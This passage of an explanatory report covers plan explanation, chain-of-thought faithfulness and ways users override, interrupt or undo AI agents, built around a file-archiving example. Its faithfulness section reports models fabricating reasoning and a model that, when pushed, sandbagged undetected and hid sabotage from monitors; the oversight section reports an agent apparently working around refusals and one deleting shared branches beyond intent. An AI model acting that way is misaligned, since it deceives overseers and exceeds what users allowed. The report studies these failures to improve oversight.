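3. The planner solves Π × φ. Of the 72 original plans, 18 satisfy φ, and it returns one of them.
4. The system displays the two plans side by side.

| | Original plan | Plan that satisfies φ |
|---|---|---|
| Files selected | Last modified in 2025 | Closed projects |
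| Space freed | 300 gigabytes | 250 gigabytes |
| Copying time | 50–100 minutes | 42–83 minutes |
| Riverside's contract | Leaves the drive | Stays |

The comparison shows the user that the alternative would require 50 gigabytes, and what it would save. The user can accept the original plan, keep the new one, or add another constraint and repeat the process. The new plan may even be better than the original by the planner's own measure, because many planners return a workable plan without proving it is the best.

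If there is no register, Π × φ has no solution. The system can then explain why the alternative fails by reporting the precondition that failed. It can also look for a small change that would make the problem solvable, which planning researchers call an *excuse*. Here, the excuse might be a list of closed projects, which the user could type in five minutes.

The method depends on the user and the planner sharing a vocabulary. A user can ask for "closed projects only" if the planner has a term for closed projects, but can't ask for "files that somebody would miss", because the planner has no term for them. The user also has to think of the foil, so listing the alternatives in the record makes it much easier to ask a useful question.

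Language-model agents can handle a much wider range of foils, but the comparison is less exact. A user can have the agent plan again with the extra instruction "select closed projects only". The new plan may also change the destination or the compression, by chance or as a side effect of the added instruction. Running each version several times would help separate the effect of the foil from ordinary variation.

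### Correcting the user's picture of the task

Sometimes a user finds a plan strange because they are mistaken about the task. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a Fetch robot that has to carry a block to another place. The robot picks up the block, tucks in its arm, drives there and puts the block down. Someone who doesn't know that the robot may topple with its arm out will think the tuck wastes time.

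The researchers call their remedy *model reconciliation*. The system compares its own model of the task with the user's and looks for the smallest correction to the user's model that makes the plan the best one in that model too. For the Fetch robot, the correction is "moving requires a tucked arm". The models also differ on other facts, such as that moving requires the robot to crouch and that tucking the arm makes it crouch. The explanation leaves these out because the user can understand why the robot tucks its arm without them.

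In the formal version, Mᴿ is the system's model and Mᴴ is the user's. C(π, M) is the cost of plan π in model M, and C*(M) is the cost of the cheapest plan in M. The system's plan π* is the cheapest in its own model but not in the user's:

C(π*, Mᴿ) = C*(Mᴿ), but C(π*, Mᴴ) > C*(Mᴴ).

An explanation is a set of corrections, each of which agrees with Mᴿ. Applying them to Mᴴ gives an updated model, M̂. The explanation is *complete* if

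C(π*, M̂) = C*(M̂),

and *minimally complete* if no smaller set of corrections achieves this. A program can find such a set by starting from the user's model and trying one correction at a time, then combinations of them, until the plan becomes the cheapest.

In the archiving example, the user may wrongly believe that the drive has a register of closed projects. The user's model then contains a plan that would spare Riverside, and the system's plan looks careless by comparison. Telling the user that there is no register removes that plan from their model, so the system doesn't need to mention the server's capacity or the network's speed.

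A minimal explanation can stop working when the user learns more. A correction that explains today's plan may make yesterday's plan look wrong to the user, who still lacks other facts. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore also define a longer kind of explanation that stays valid whatever else the user learns about the system's model.

#### Tests with people

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) tested the idea in a follow-up subtitled *An Empirical Study*. It used a mock search-and-rescue mission in which rubble had made one team member's map out of date. In the first experiment, 22 participants explained routes by marking corrections on that map. Those not told to be brief mostly marked every difference between the two maps, while those who had to use as little information as possible mostly produced minimally complete explanations. Participants were more confident that map corrections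 were necessary than that they were sufficient. Many added written comments, some of which compared the route's cost with that of particular alternatives.

In the second experiment, 27 participants judged whether a robot's route was the best possible or merely workable. They earned 50 points for a correct answer, lost 20 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for asking for an explanation. Most of those who asked for an explanation then judged correctly. Participants who just trusted the robot would also have got many answers right, since its route was often the best. But participants also did well when the explanation proved only that a route would work, so trust is unlikely to account for the whole result.

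In the same experiment, the robot's best routes had an average cost of 5.5 and needed an average of 2.5 corrections to the user's map. Explicable routes, which looked best on that map, needed no corrections but had a cost of 16. Explaining a surprising route can therefore let the robot use one with a much lower cost than a route the user would expect.

#### Unknown models and different values

The main practical difficulty is that a system rarely knows what its user believes. In the experiments, the researchers drew both maps, so the robot could compare them exactly. The 2017 paper also assumes that the system has the user's model, in the same format as its own. If an archiving agent wrongly assumes that the user knows there is no register, it will leave out the one fact the user needs.

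The method also assumes that the user can plan as well as the machine. In the second experiment, participants still asked for an explanation about a third of the time when the route was the best one on their own map. They had all the necessary facts but hadn't worked out the answer, or weren't sure of it. A comparison with the route they had in mind would have helped them more than another fact.

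A more serious objection is that the user and the system may have all the same facts but different goals. Suppose the register exists and both have the information that Riverside's contract will leave the drive. The system counts only the space it frees, while the user would gladly give up 50 gigabytes to keep files that colleagues read. More facts about the drive won't make the system's plan the best one for this user.

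The formal method could still produce an "explanation", because its models include goals and costs as well as facts. It could correct the user's model so that losing the contract costs nothing, making the plan optimal, but this amounts to telling the user what to want. The corrections always move the user's model towards the system's, although the 2017 paper allows the user to respond by negotiating a change to the system's model.

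Krarup and colleagues' method suits such disagreements better. They focus on differences in constraints and preferences, citing co-author David Smith's earlier argument that these often prompt questions about mission plans. A user who dislikes the new plan can still keep the constraint that led to it, whereas a user given a correction can only believe or disbelieve it. A sensible system would correct the user when they have a fact wrong, and otherwise show the alternatives and let them choose.

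### Choosing the level of detail

A complete explanation can be too detailed. In *Hierarchical Expertise-Level Modeling for User Specific Robot-Behavior Explanations*, Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2018) describe a Mars rover that returns to its lander before collecting a rock sample. An operator asks why it doesn't go straight to the rock. The rover has to recharge first, but the explanation could range from "the battery is too low" to a list of every action's energy needs.

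Their method uses a *lattice*, which here means a set of models arranged from the most detailed to the most abstract. Each step up the lattice drops one fact. In the rover example, the operator may be unaware of up to four facts, three about battery levels and one about storage, so there can be as many as 2⁴ = 16 models. The system doesn't know which of them the operator has in mind, but the question provides a clue:

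1. The system finds the models in which the operator's suggestion would work. The operator's own model must be among them.
2. From these, it takes the most abstract ones. An explanation that works for someone who knows so little also works for someone who knows more.
3. It looks for the cheapest set of missing facts that makes the suggestion fail.

Here the operator only needs to know that the rover can't sample rock unless its battery is above 75%. The explanation can leave out the other battery levels and the storage. In another rover problem, the smallest explanation required two changes to the user's model, while explaining everything would have required 55.

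A more detailed question gets a more detailed answer. Sreedharan and colleagues showed this with a robot that put away groceries and needed help to get a jar of sugar onto a high shelf. A user who asked only why the robot didn't finish the job itself was told that it couldn't reach the shelf, while an expert who suggested a particular grip on the jar was told that the arm would hit the table.

The researchers tested how quickly their programs found explanations, but not whether people liked the explanations. They also assumed that the user's view is a simplified version of the truth. This is true of an operator who has never thought about batteries, but not of someone who believes that all of last year's projects have ended. That belief is false, and the system has to correct it before more detail will help.

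#### Do people explain by simplifying?

*How Humans Explain the Difference in the Quality of Plans* (Krarup, Coles and colleagues, 2026) studies whether people use abstraction when they explain why one plan is worse than another. An abstraction here is a version of the problem with some restriction removed. Suppose a delivery takes longer with truck 2 than with truck 1. "Truck 2 takes a longer route" describes the difference, but if removing the weight limit on a bridge makes the two trucks equally fast, the weight limit is a cause of it.

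The researchers measure how much of a difference an abstraction explains. Let D be the difference in quality between the original plan and the constrained one, and D′ the difference that remains after the abstraction. The *degree of convergence* is

1 − D′/D.

Suppose the 50-gigabyte difference between the two archiving plans consists of old files from running projects, and 40 gigabytes of those files belong to Riverside. If the planner treats Riverside as closed, the difference shrinks to 10 gigabytes and the degree of convergence is 1 − 10/50 = 0.8. Riverside explains most of the difference, so the system could mention it before any other project.

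Twenty participants each answered eight questions about four tasks, such as delivering food or operating a rover, which produced 160 explanations. The researchers classed 123 of them as causal and 37 as descriptive. They matched 151 of the 160 (94%) to at least one abstraction. Of the 265 abstractions they found, 60% removed the difference completely, and most of these left the quality of the original plan unchanged.

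The 94% figure calls for some caution because the researchers counted an abstraction whenever a participant cited a feature of the task that could be removed from the formal problem, such as a travel time. Almost any sensible explanation cites such a feature. The study is therefore good evidence that people pick out a few relevant features, but weaker evidence that they mentally solve a simpler problem. The researchers also expected most explanations to rest on a single abstraction, but only 71 of the 151 did, so designers shouldn't limit every explanation to one cause.

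Some explanations were also wrong. Removing the cited feature made no difference for 48 of the 265 abstractions. Several participants gave a plausible explanation that only this test showed to be wrong. They thought that a satellite needed longer because it had to switch on a second instrument, but it could do that while doing something else.

### Whether the stated reason is the real one

A machine's explanation can also be plausible but mistaken. The comparison of archiving plans suggests that the planner selected by last-modified date to free 50 more gigabytes. But selecting by folder name would have freed even more, so the extra space can't be the whole reason. The planner may just have tried the methods in the order their author listed them.

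A saved record of the search would show whether the order of the methods determined the planner's choice. An engineer can also test this by reversing the order and running the planner again. If the choice changes while everything else stays the same, the order made the difference.

Language models leave no such record of methods, but many write out their reasoning before they answer or act. Researchers call this text a *chain of thought*, and call it *faithful* if it reflects how the model reached its answer. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) summarises several reasons to doubt that these chains are faithful. When researchers cut a chain short or put errors into it, the model often gave the same answer. When they planted a misleading hint in the prompt, models followed the hint without mentioning it.

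*One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) reports that Anthropic traced the computations of Claude 3.5 Haiku and found cases in which the model, when given an answer, made up a plausible derivation that didn't match its computation.

These results don't make every chain of thought worthless. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports earlier findings that the written steps influence the answer much more in some tasks than in others. Researchers also disagree about what the tests with hints prove. A reply cited in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) argues in its title that a chain can be faithful without mentioning the hint. An incomplete account isn't necessarily invented, but it may leave out the part a user needs to understand why an agent removed a contract.

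Newer models may make this harder. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September with the release of GPT-6 Astra, reported that the model had lower monitorability than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that an observer reading its reasoning was less able to detect misbehaviour. Astra was better at controlling what it wrote in its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without detection and sometimes hid acts of sabotage. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model's documentation, which calls the decrease "substantial".

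OpenAI's findings come largely from tests that instructed the model to hide something, and an archiving agent normally has no such instruction. OpenAI also found Astra better aligned than its predecessor, with about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. The report therefore shows that reading the reasoning is becoming a less dependable check, but not that Astra's everyday explanations are false. OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods that go beyond reading the reasoning. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*, OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper that called this kind of monitoring "fragile".

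Researchers can test whether a system's written reasoning guides its actions by changing the reasoning and checking whether the actions change with it. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) describes such a test for systems that act in the physical world. If a driving system's reasoning includes the step "keep to the lane" and researchers replace it with "turn right", a faithful system has to turn right. If it stays in its lane, something other than the written step is guiding it.

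Users can test an agent's explanation by changing the circumstances it cites, even though they usually can't edit its reasoning. Suppose an agent says it selected files by date because there was no register of closed projects. A user can run it twenty times on a copy of the drive without a register and twenty times on a copy with one. If it selects by date in 19 runs of each set, the missing register hardly mattered. If it selects files from closed projects instead in 15 of the runs with a register, the stated reason has good support.

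An agent can also write its rule as a short program and let the program select the files. *Lie to Me* describes a similar approach, where a model translates a question into code before solving it so anyone can check the steps that produce the answer. For the archiving job, the program would prove which rule selected Riverside's contract, but it wouldn't explain why the model wrote that rule and not another.

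How much the accuracy of the agent's stated reasons matters depends on how the user will use them. To decide about this year's archive, the user needs to know what each rule would remove, and can check that against the drive even if the stated reasons are wrong. For next year's archive, the actual reason matters. If the agent selected by date because there was no register, creating one will protect the running projects. If it did so out of habit, the user could spend a week building the register and still lose the files.

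## How the user can change, stop or undo a filled-in choice

A user who learns that the archiving agent's rule would remove Riverside's contract still needs a way to prevent it. An *override* is a user's act of changing, stopping or undoing a filled-in choice. The user can do this in four ways:

- edit the plan before the agent carries it out;
- add a constraint or some advice and have the agent plan again;
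- interrupt the agent while it works;
- undo what the agent has done.

Changing, stopping or undoing a filled-in choice works only if the user knows about the choice, has time to respond and can judge whether it is a good one. If the agent has already acted, the action must also be reversible.

### Editing a plan and advising a planner

A user who edits a plan by hand has to find every other step that the change affects. Suppose the drive has a register of closed projects, and before the archiving agent starts, the user changes step 2 of its plan from listing the files dated 2025 to listing the files of closed projects. The edited plan won't work, because step 1 still reads dates and no step reads the register.

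The user also has to see that the plan needs editing. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) examined how users' involvement in planning and execution affected their trust and the results. In the experiment, 248 people used language-model agents for six everyday tasks, such as booking flights and paying by credit card. The agents wrote a plan and then carried it out in a simulation. They could work well when the plan was good and users helped carry it out where necessary, but users easily misjudged how far to trust an agent whose plan seemed plausible. "Select the files by last-modified date" seems very plausible, so being able to edit that step might not have saved Riverside.

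With advice, the planner works out the consequences of a change. Myers (1996), in *Strategic Advice for Hierarchical Planners*, describes an "Advisable Planner" that accepts recommendations in terms that are meaningful to the user. It treats them as constraints on the finished plan and on the choices made during refinement. Myers (2000), in *Domain Metatheories*, distinguishes two forms:

- **Role advice** concerns what to use in a given capacity: "Stay in 3-star ensuite hotels while vacationing in Scotland."
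- **Method advice** concerns the approach: "Don't fly between cities less than 200 miles apart."

Both examples include the circumstances in which they apply, so the traveller doesn't have to find and edit each flight or hotel. For this to work, someone must first label the planner's methods with features such as "air" or "land". A missing label can keep the planner from following the advice, but it can't make the planner produce an illegal plan.

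Under what Myers calls strict enforcement, the planner returns no plan if it can't follow all the advice. A user who wanted space today and thirty days for colleagues to object would get nothing, because none of the 72 archiving plans offers both. Myers also describes relaxed enforcement, which lets the planner drop some of the advice. The planner then chooses what to drop, and the system should tell the user about that choice too.

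Users can only give advice about what they have in mind. A planner can also use Myers's labels to generate plans that differ in ways people care about. For a holiday, one plan might aim for low cost and another for comfort. An archiving planner could offer one plan that frees the most space and another that disrupts colleagues least. A user who had forgotten Riverside might remember it on seeing that only the second plan leaves it alone.

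Language-model agents accept advice in ordinary English and need no labels. But unlike Myers's 1996 algorithm, they don't guarantee that every plan they return follows the advice.

### Interrupting the agent

A user can interrupt an agent without having foreseen the problem, but must notice it in time. The user must then redirect the agent, which can be harder than stopping it. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who work with coding agents. One found that agents didn't get back on track after a correction, so the developer had to stop them, rewrite the instruction and start again.

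Starting again throws away work that was fine, a complaint that Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026) heard from experienced users. Their paper, *From Watching to Steering*, describes VibeTrace, a tool they built to display a coding agent's actions as a branching diagram. The user can *fork* the run by going back to an earlier step and continuing from there with new instructions.

In one case, a user asked an agent to build a web application that suggests meals. The agent picked a visual style and colours without asking, and the user disliked them. He forked the run just before the agent began to build, which kept the list of features they had already agreed on. He then told the agent to settle the design with him first, and it asked several questions about style before continuing.

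Yan and colleagues tested whether the diagram helps people understand what an agent did. Twenty participants each answered ten questions about recorded runs, such as where an error occurred. With VibeTrace, they answered 95% correctly and took an average of 44 seconds, compared with 76% and 100 seconds with ordinary logs. This is good evidence that users can find a mistake faster, but the test didn't measure how well they corrected it. A fork can't take back an email the agent has already sent.

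Refusing permission for an action is a milder form of interruption, but it is often unclear what the user means by it. One developer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several of an agent's requests. The agent eventually stopped asking but carried on working, and the developer felt it had found a way around the refusals. The paper points out that an agent may have found a legitimate alternative, and that tools should let users distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach.

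Suppose the user refuses to let the archiving agent delete Riverside's files. The agent could move them to an external disk, which frees the same space but still leaves the team without its contract. The instruction "Leave running projects on the drive" would rule out the move, so the user should state the limit as well as refuse the action.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a setting in which a second model blocks actions that look dangerous. The system gives the agent the reason for each block and tells it to find a safer way, not to work around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, the system stops the agent and refers the matter to the user. The same rule would suit a user's refusals, since repeated refusals suggest that the agent has misunderstood the user's objection.

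Stopping at the wrong moment can itself do damage. If the user stops the archiving agent halfway through step 6, some files are gone, others remain, and the user can only tell which by checking the log. A well-designed agent would finish or reverse its current batch before stopping.

### Undoing what the agent did

Undoing a choice gives the user the most time, because the user can discover the problem after the work is finished. It requires a saved copy of the earlier version of whatever the agent changed. Developers often have one, since programs such as Git store earlier versions of their code.

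Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million actions by agents that use the company's models, and found that only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Even at that rate, a job with 100 actions would have a 55% chance of containing at least one irreversible action if such actions were spread evenly and independently. They are probably concentrated in certain kinds of work, so most jobs may contain none and some may contain many. Anthropic's model Claude classified the actions, and it couldn't always distinguish real actions from tests.

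Users also can't easily tell which actions they can undo. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that permission requests show whether the user can reverse an action and how. For step 6 of the archiving plan, the request could show that a checked copy exists and that restoring everything would take 50 to 100 minutes.

### Changing the archiving rule before and after deletion

As before, the agent has selected 300 gigabytes by last-modified date, including 50 from running projects. The user receives the assumption record while the agent is still copying and replies "closed projects only". The agent then changes course as follows:

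1. It reads the register and makes a new list, L′, which contains the 250 gigabytes from closed projects.
2. It lets the copy finish. The archive will contain 50 gigabytes that it doesn't need, but packing everything again would take longer.
3. It checks the copy as planned.
4. It deletes only the files on L′.

Riverside's contract never leaves the drive. The user gives up 50 gigabytes of free space and wastes some room on the server. If the extra copies would break a client's contract, the agent has to remove them from the archive as well.

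Now suppose that the user doesn't read the record, and a colleague reports the missing contract two days after step 6. The correction is the same, but the agent has more to do:

1. It compares L with L′ to find everything that the old rule removed and the new rule would have kept. The user complained about one contract, but the rule also removed the other files from running projects.
2. It checks that the drive still has 50 gigabytes free. If the video team has filled the space, someone has to decide what goes.
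3. It looks for conflicts. If a colleague has written a replacement for the contract in the meantime, restoring the old one under the same name would destroy the new work, so the agent has to ask.
4. It copies the files back, which takes 8 to 17 minutes at the speeds assumed earlier, and restores their dates and access rights.
5. It reports which files it restored and which conflicts remain.

Copying the contract back is easy, but only because there is a checked copy to restore it from. Restoring it doesn't undo the two days the team spent without it. If someone sent the client an outdated version in that time, the agent can't undo that.

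### What users do when they oversee agents

*Let the Agent Do It?* surveyed software practitioners after its interviews. The first two figures in the table come from 115 respondents and the others from 107.

| What respondents reported doing | Share |
|---|---|
| Reviewing the agent's changes by hand | 73.9% |
| Checking its reasoning, trace or logs | 67.0% |
| Interrupting, redirecting or stopping it | 69.2% |
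| Checking the result at the end | 52.3% |
| Setting limits in advance | 50.5% |
| Letting it run with little monitoring | 40.2% |
| Reviewing changes step by step | 30.8% |

These figures suggest that most practitioners use some form of oversight, but they do not show how often or how well. The respondents were volunteers describing their own habits, and 42.1% said they sometimes cut short or skip their review of the agent's reasoning. One interviewee, who had three hours to deliver something, planned to ship it unread if it worked.

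Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers set limits in advance, planned with the agent and reviewed the result, but rarely watched it work. The researchers suggest the developers rarely watched because they gave agents small tasks that finished quickly. Twelve of the 17 developers worked for the same large technology company as the researchers, so other workplaces may differ.

Several of these developers treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done. This could undermine an override, because a user might change the archiving plan to "closed projects only", see the new wording and never check which files the agent deleted. Checking that an override worked also takes effort. Developers had to review all the code again after each correction, because the agent might have changed something else.

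Users who do look may lack the knowledge to judge what they see. One developer had published a feature in a programming language he had learned only a month before, after reviewing every line and deciding they "looked legit". Chou, Choudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Vibe-GUIDE*, tried to help with a live diagram of how a project's parts fit together. They gave it to eight developers, while eight others had only a chat window. Both groups finished every task and scored similarly on the main test of how well they understood the project. Those with the diagram understood the relationships between parts better, but also found the work more mentally demanding. With only 16 people, the study is too small to settle how much such diagrams help.

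Data from real use avoid the problem of self-reports. Anthropic found that new users of its coding agent, Claude Code, turned off all approval requests in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (periods from when the agent starts working until it stops), compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that as people gain experience, they continue to oversee the agent but shift from approving actions beforehand to stepping in when something goes wrong.

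The figures fit this account but don't prove it. The Decoder emphasised that experienced users don't intervene much more often, and the difference is only four turns in a hundred. Experienced users may also have longer turns, which leave more time for an interruption, so their rate per hour could be the same or lower. And people who stay for 750 sessions may have differed from other users at the start.

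Many interruptions have nothing to do with rejecting a filled-in choice. In Anthropic's sample, the most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or a correction, at 32%. Another 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 5% because the user had changed the requirements.

### Approving every step or only selected ones

If the agent needs approval for every action, the user can refuse any irreversible action before it happens, and no one has to decide in advance which actions are dangerous. This is probably the right arrangement for a job with three bank transfers.

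The usual reply is that people stop paying attention. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users accept 93% of permission requests. That alone doesn't show carelessness, since a careful user would also accept 93% if 93% of the actions were fine. *Let the Agent Do It?* provides stronger evidence. In its survey, 33.6% of respondents had become less careful about requests over time, and 20.6% approved them by default. It also cites an experiment in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions and explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far.

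Answering quickly makes the problem worse. In their paper on Hedwig, Shukla and colleagues estimate that an unnecessary check-in takes a developer two seconds. At that rate, a user could answer 200 requests in under seven minutes. But a user who can click a button in two seconds probably can't work out in that time whether a command would remove a file that a colleague needs.

A user who approves actions one at a time can also miss the choice behind them. The archiving agent determines what happens to Riverside in step 2, when it lists the files dated 2025. Most people would approve a request to read dates and write a list, because it looks harmless. In step 6, the agent asks to delete the files on L, which is what the user asked for. Someone could review all six steps attentively and approve them without seeing the question of closed projects.

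The system can instead ask for approval only at selected points, such as the milestones that just over half the engineers in Hedwig's survey preferred. Step-by-step approval is also less practical on long jobs. In Anthropic's data, people had some involvement in 87% of the actions on the simplest tasks, compared with 67% on complex ones.

Whether this is safer depends on the selection. Let *a* be the probability that a user who approves every step notices a bad action, *b* the probability that a user who sees only a few requests notices it, and *s* the probability that the selection includes it. Asking at selected points catches more bad actions if

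s × b > a.

With invented values of 0.3 for *a* and 0.9 for *b*, the selection only has to include a third of the bad actions. If the user stays alert throughout and *a* is 0.8, it has to include 89% of them.

Users find it hard to make the selection themselves. In the experiment with 113 people, rules that participants wrote in advance blocked less overreach than approving each action or having a model review it. When participants could set standing rules, they chose "ask me" for most of them, which postponed the decisions again.

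A model can choose which actions to show a person, but it misses some bad ones. Anthropic tested the automatic reviewer in its auto mode on 52 actions in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. The reviewer let 17% through, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. It wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. If such a reviewer made this choice, *s* would be about 0.83, and with *b* at 0.9 the reviewer and the person together would catch 75% of the bad actions. They would do far better than a tired user who approves everything, but slightly worse than an alert one. Anthropic likewise doesn't recommend auto mode as a replacement for careful review where the stakes are high.

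In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised that an action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. Abstract instructions make this mistake more likely. One user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and it deleted branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only those on their own computer. Because the instruction could mean either, it wasn't enough to establish that the user had agreed to delete the shared branches.

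Hedwig uses past approvals to decide when to ask, but these are a poor guide if the user gave them in a hurry, so a sensible minimum is to ask at fixed points. The archiving agent could ask once it has the list of files, again before it deletes them, and before any upload outside the organisation. The first request has to describe the choice of rule and its effect on Riverside. A request only for permission to continue would have the same weakness as asking the user to approve every step.

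### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act makes some of the conditions for an override legal duties, but only for *high-risk* systems. These are mainly systems for uses the Act lists, such as recruitment, credit scoring and law enforcement, and AI used as a safety component in regulated products such as machinery.

Under Article 13, on transparency, the provider must design the system so that the *deployer*, the organisation that uses it, can interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must also supply instructions that cover the system's capabilities, limitations and human oversight arrangements.

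Article 14 deals with the oversight itself. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- stay aware of the tendency to rely on its output too much;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or bring it to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure.

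These duties don't apply yet. A 2026 amendment postponed them to December 2027 for the listed uses and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Dhanorkar and colleagues expect such duties to clash with the shortcuts developers take to save time.

Neither article explicitly requires a system to report its filled-in choices. Suppose a recruiter tells an agent to "shortlist the ten best applicants", and the agent excludes everyone with a gap of more than a year in their employment. Article 14 requires that the recruiter be able to reject the shortlist, but it doesn't mention listing the criteria the agent added. One can argue that the recruiter can't interpret the shortlist correctly without knowing about this exclusion, and a cautious provider would report it. But that is an interpretation of a general duty, and a provider could argue that general instructions about how the system ranks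 people are enough. An agent that archives files on a shared drive would normally fall outside the high-risk rules, so its user couldn't rely on either article.
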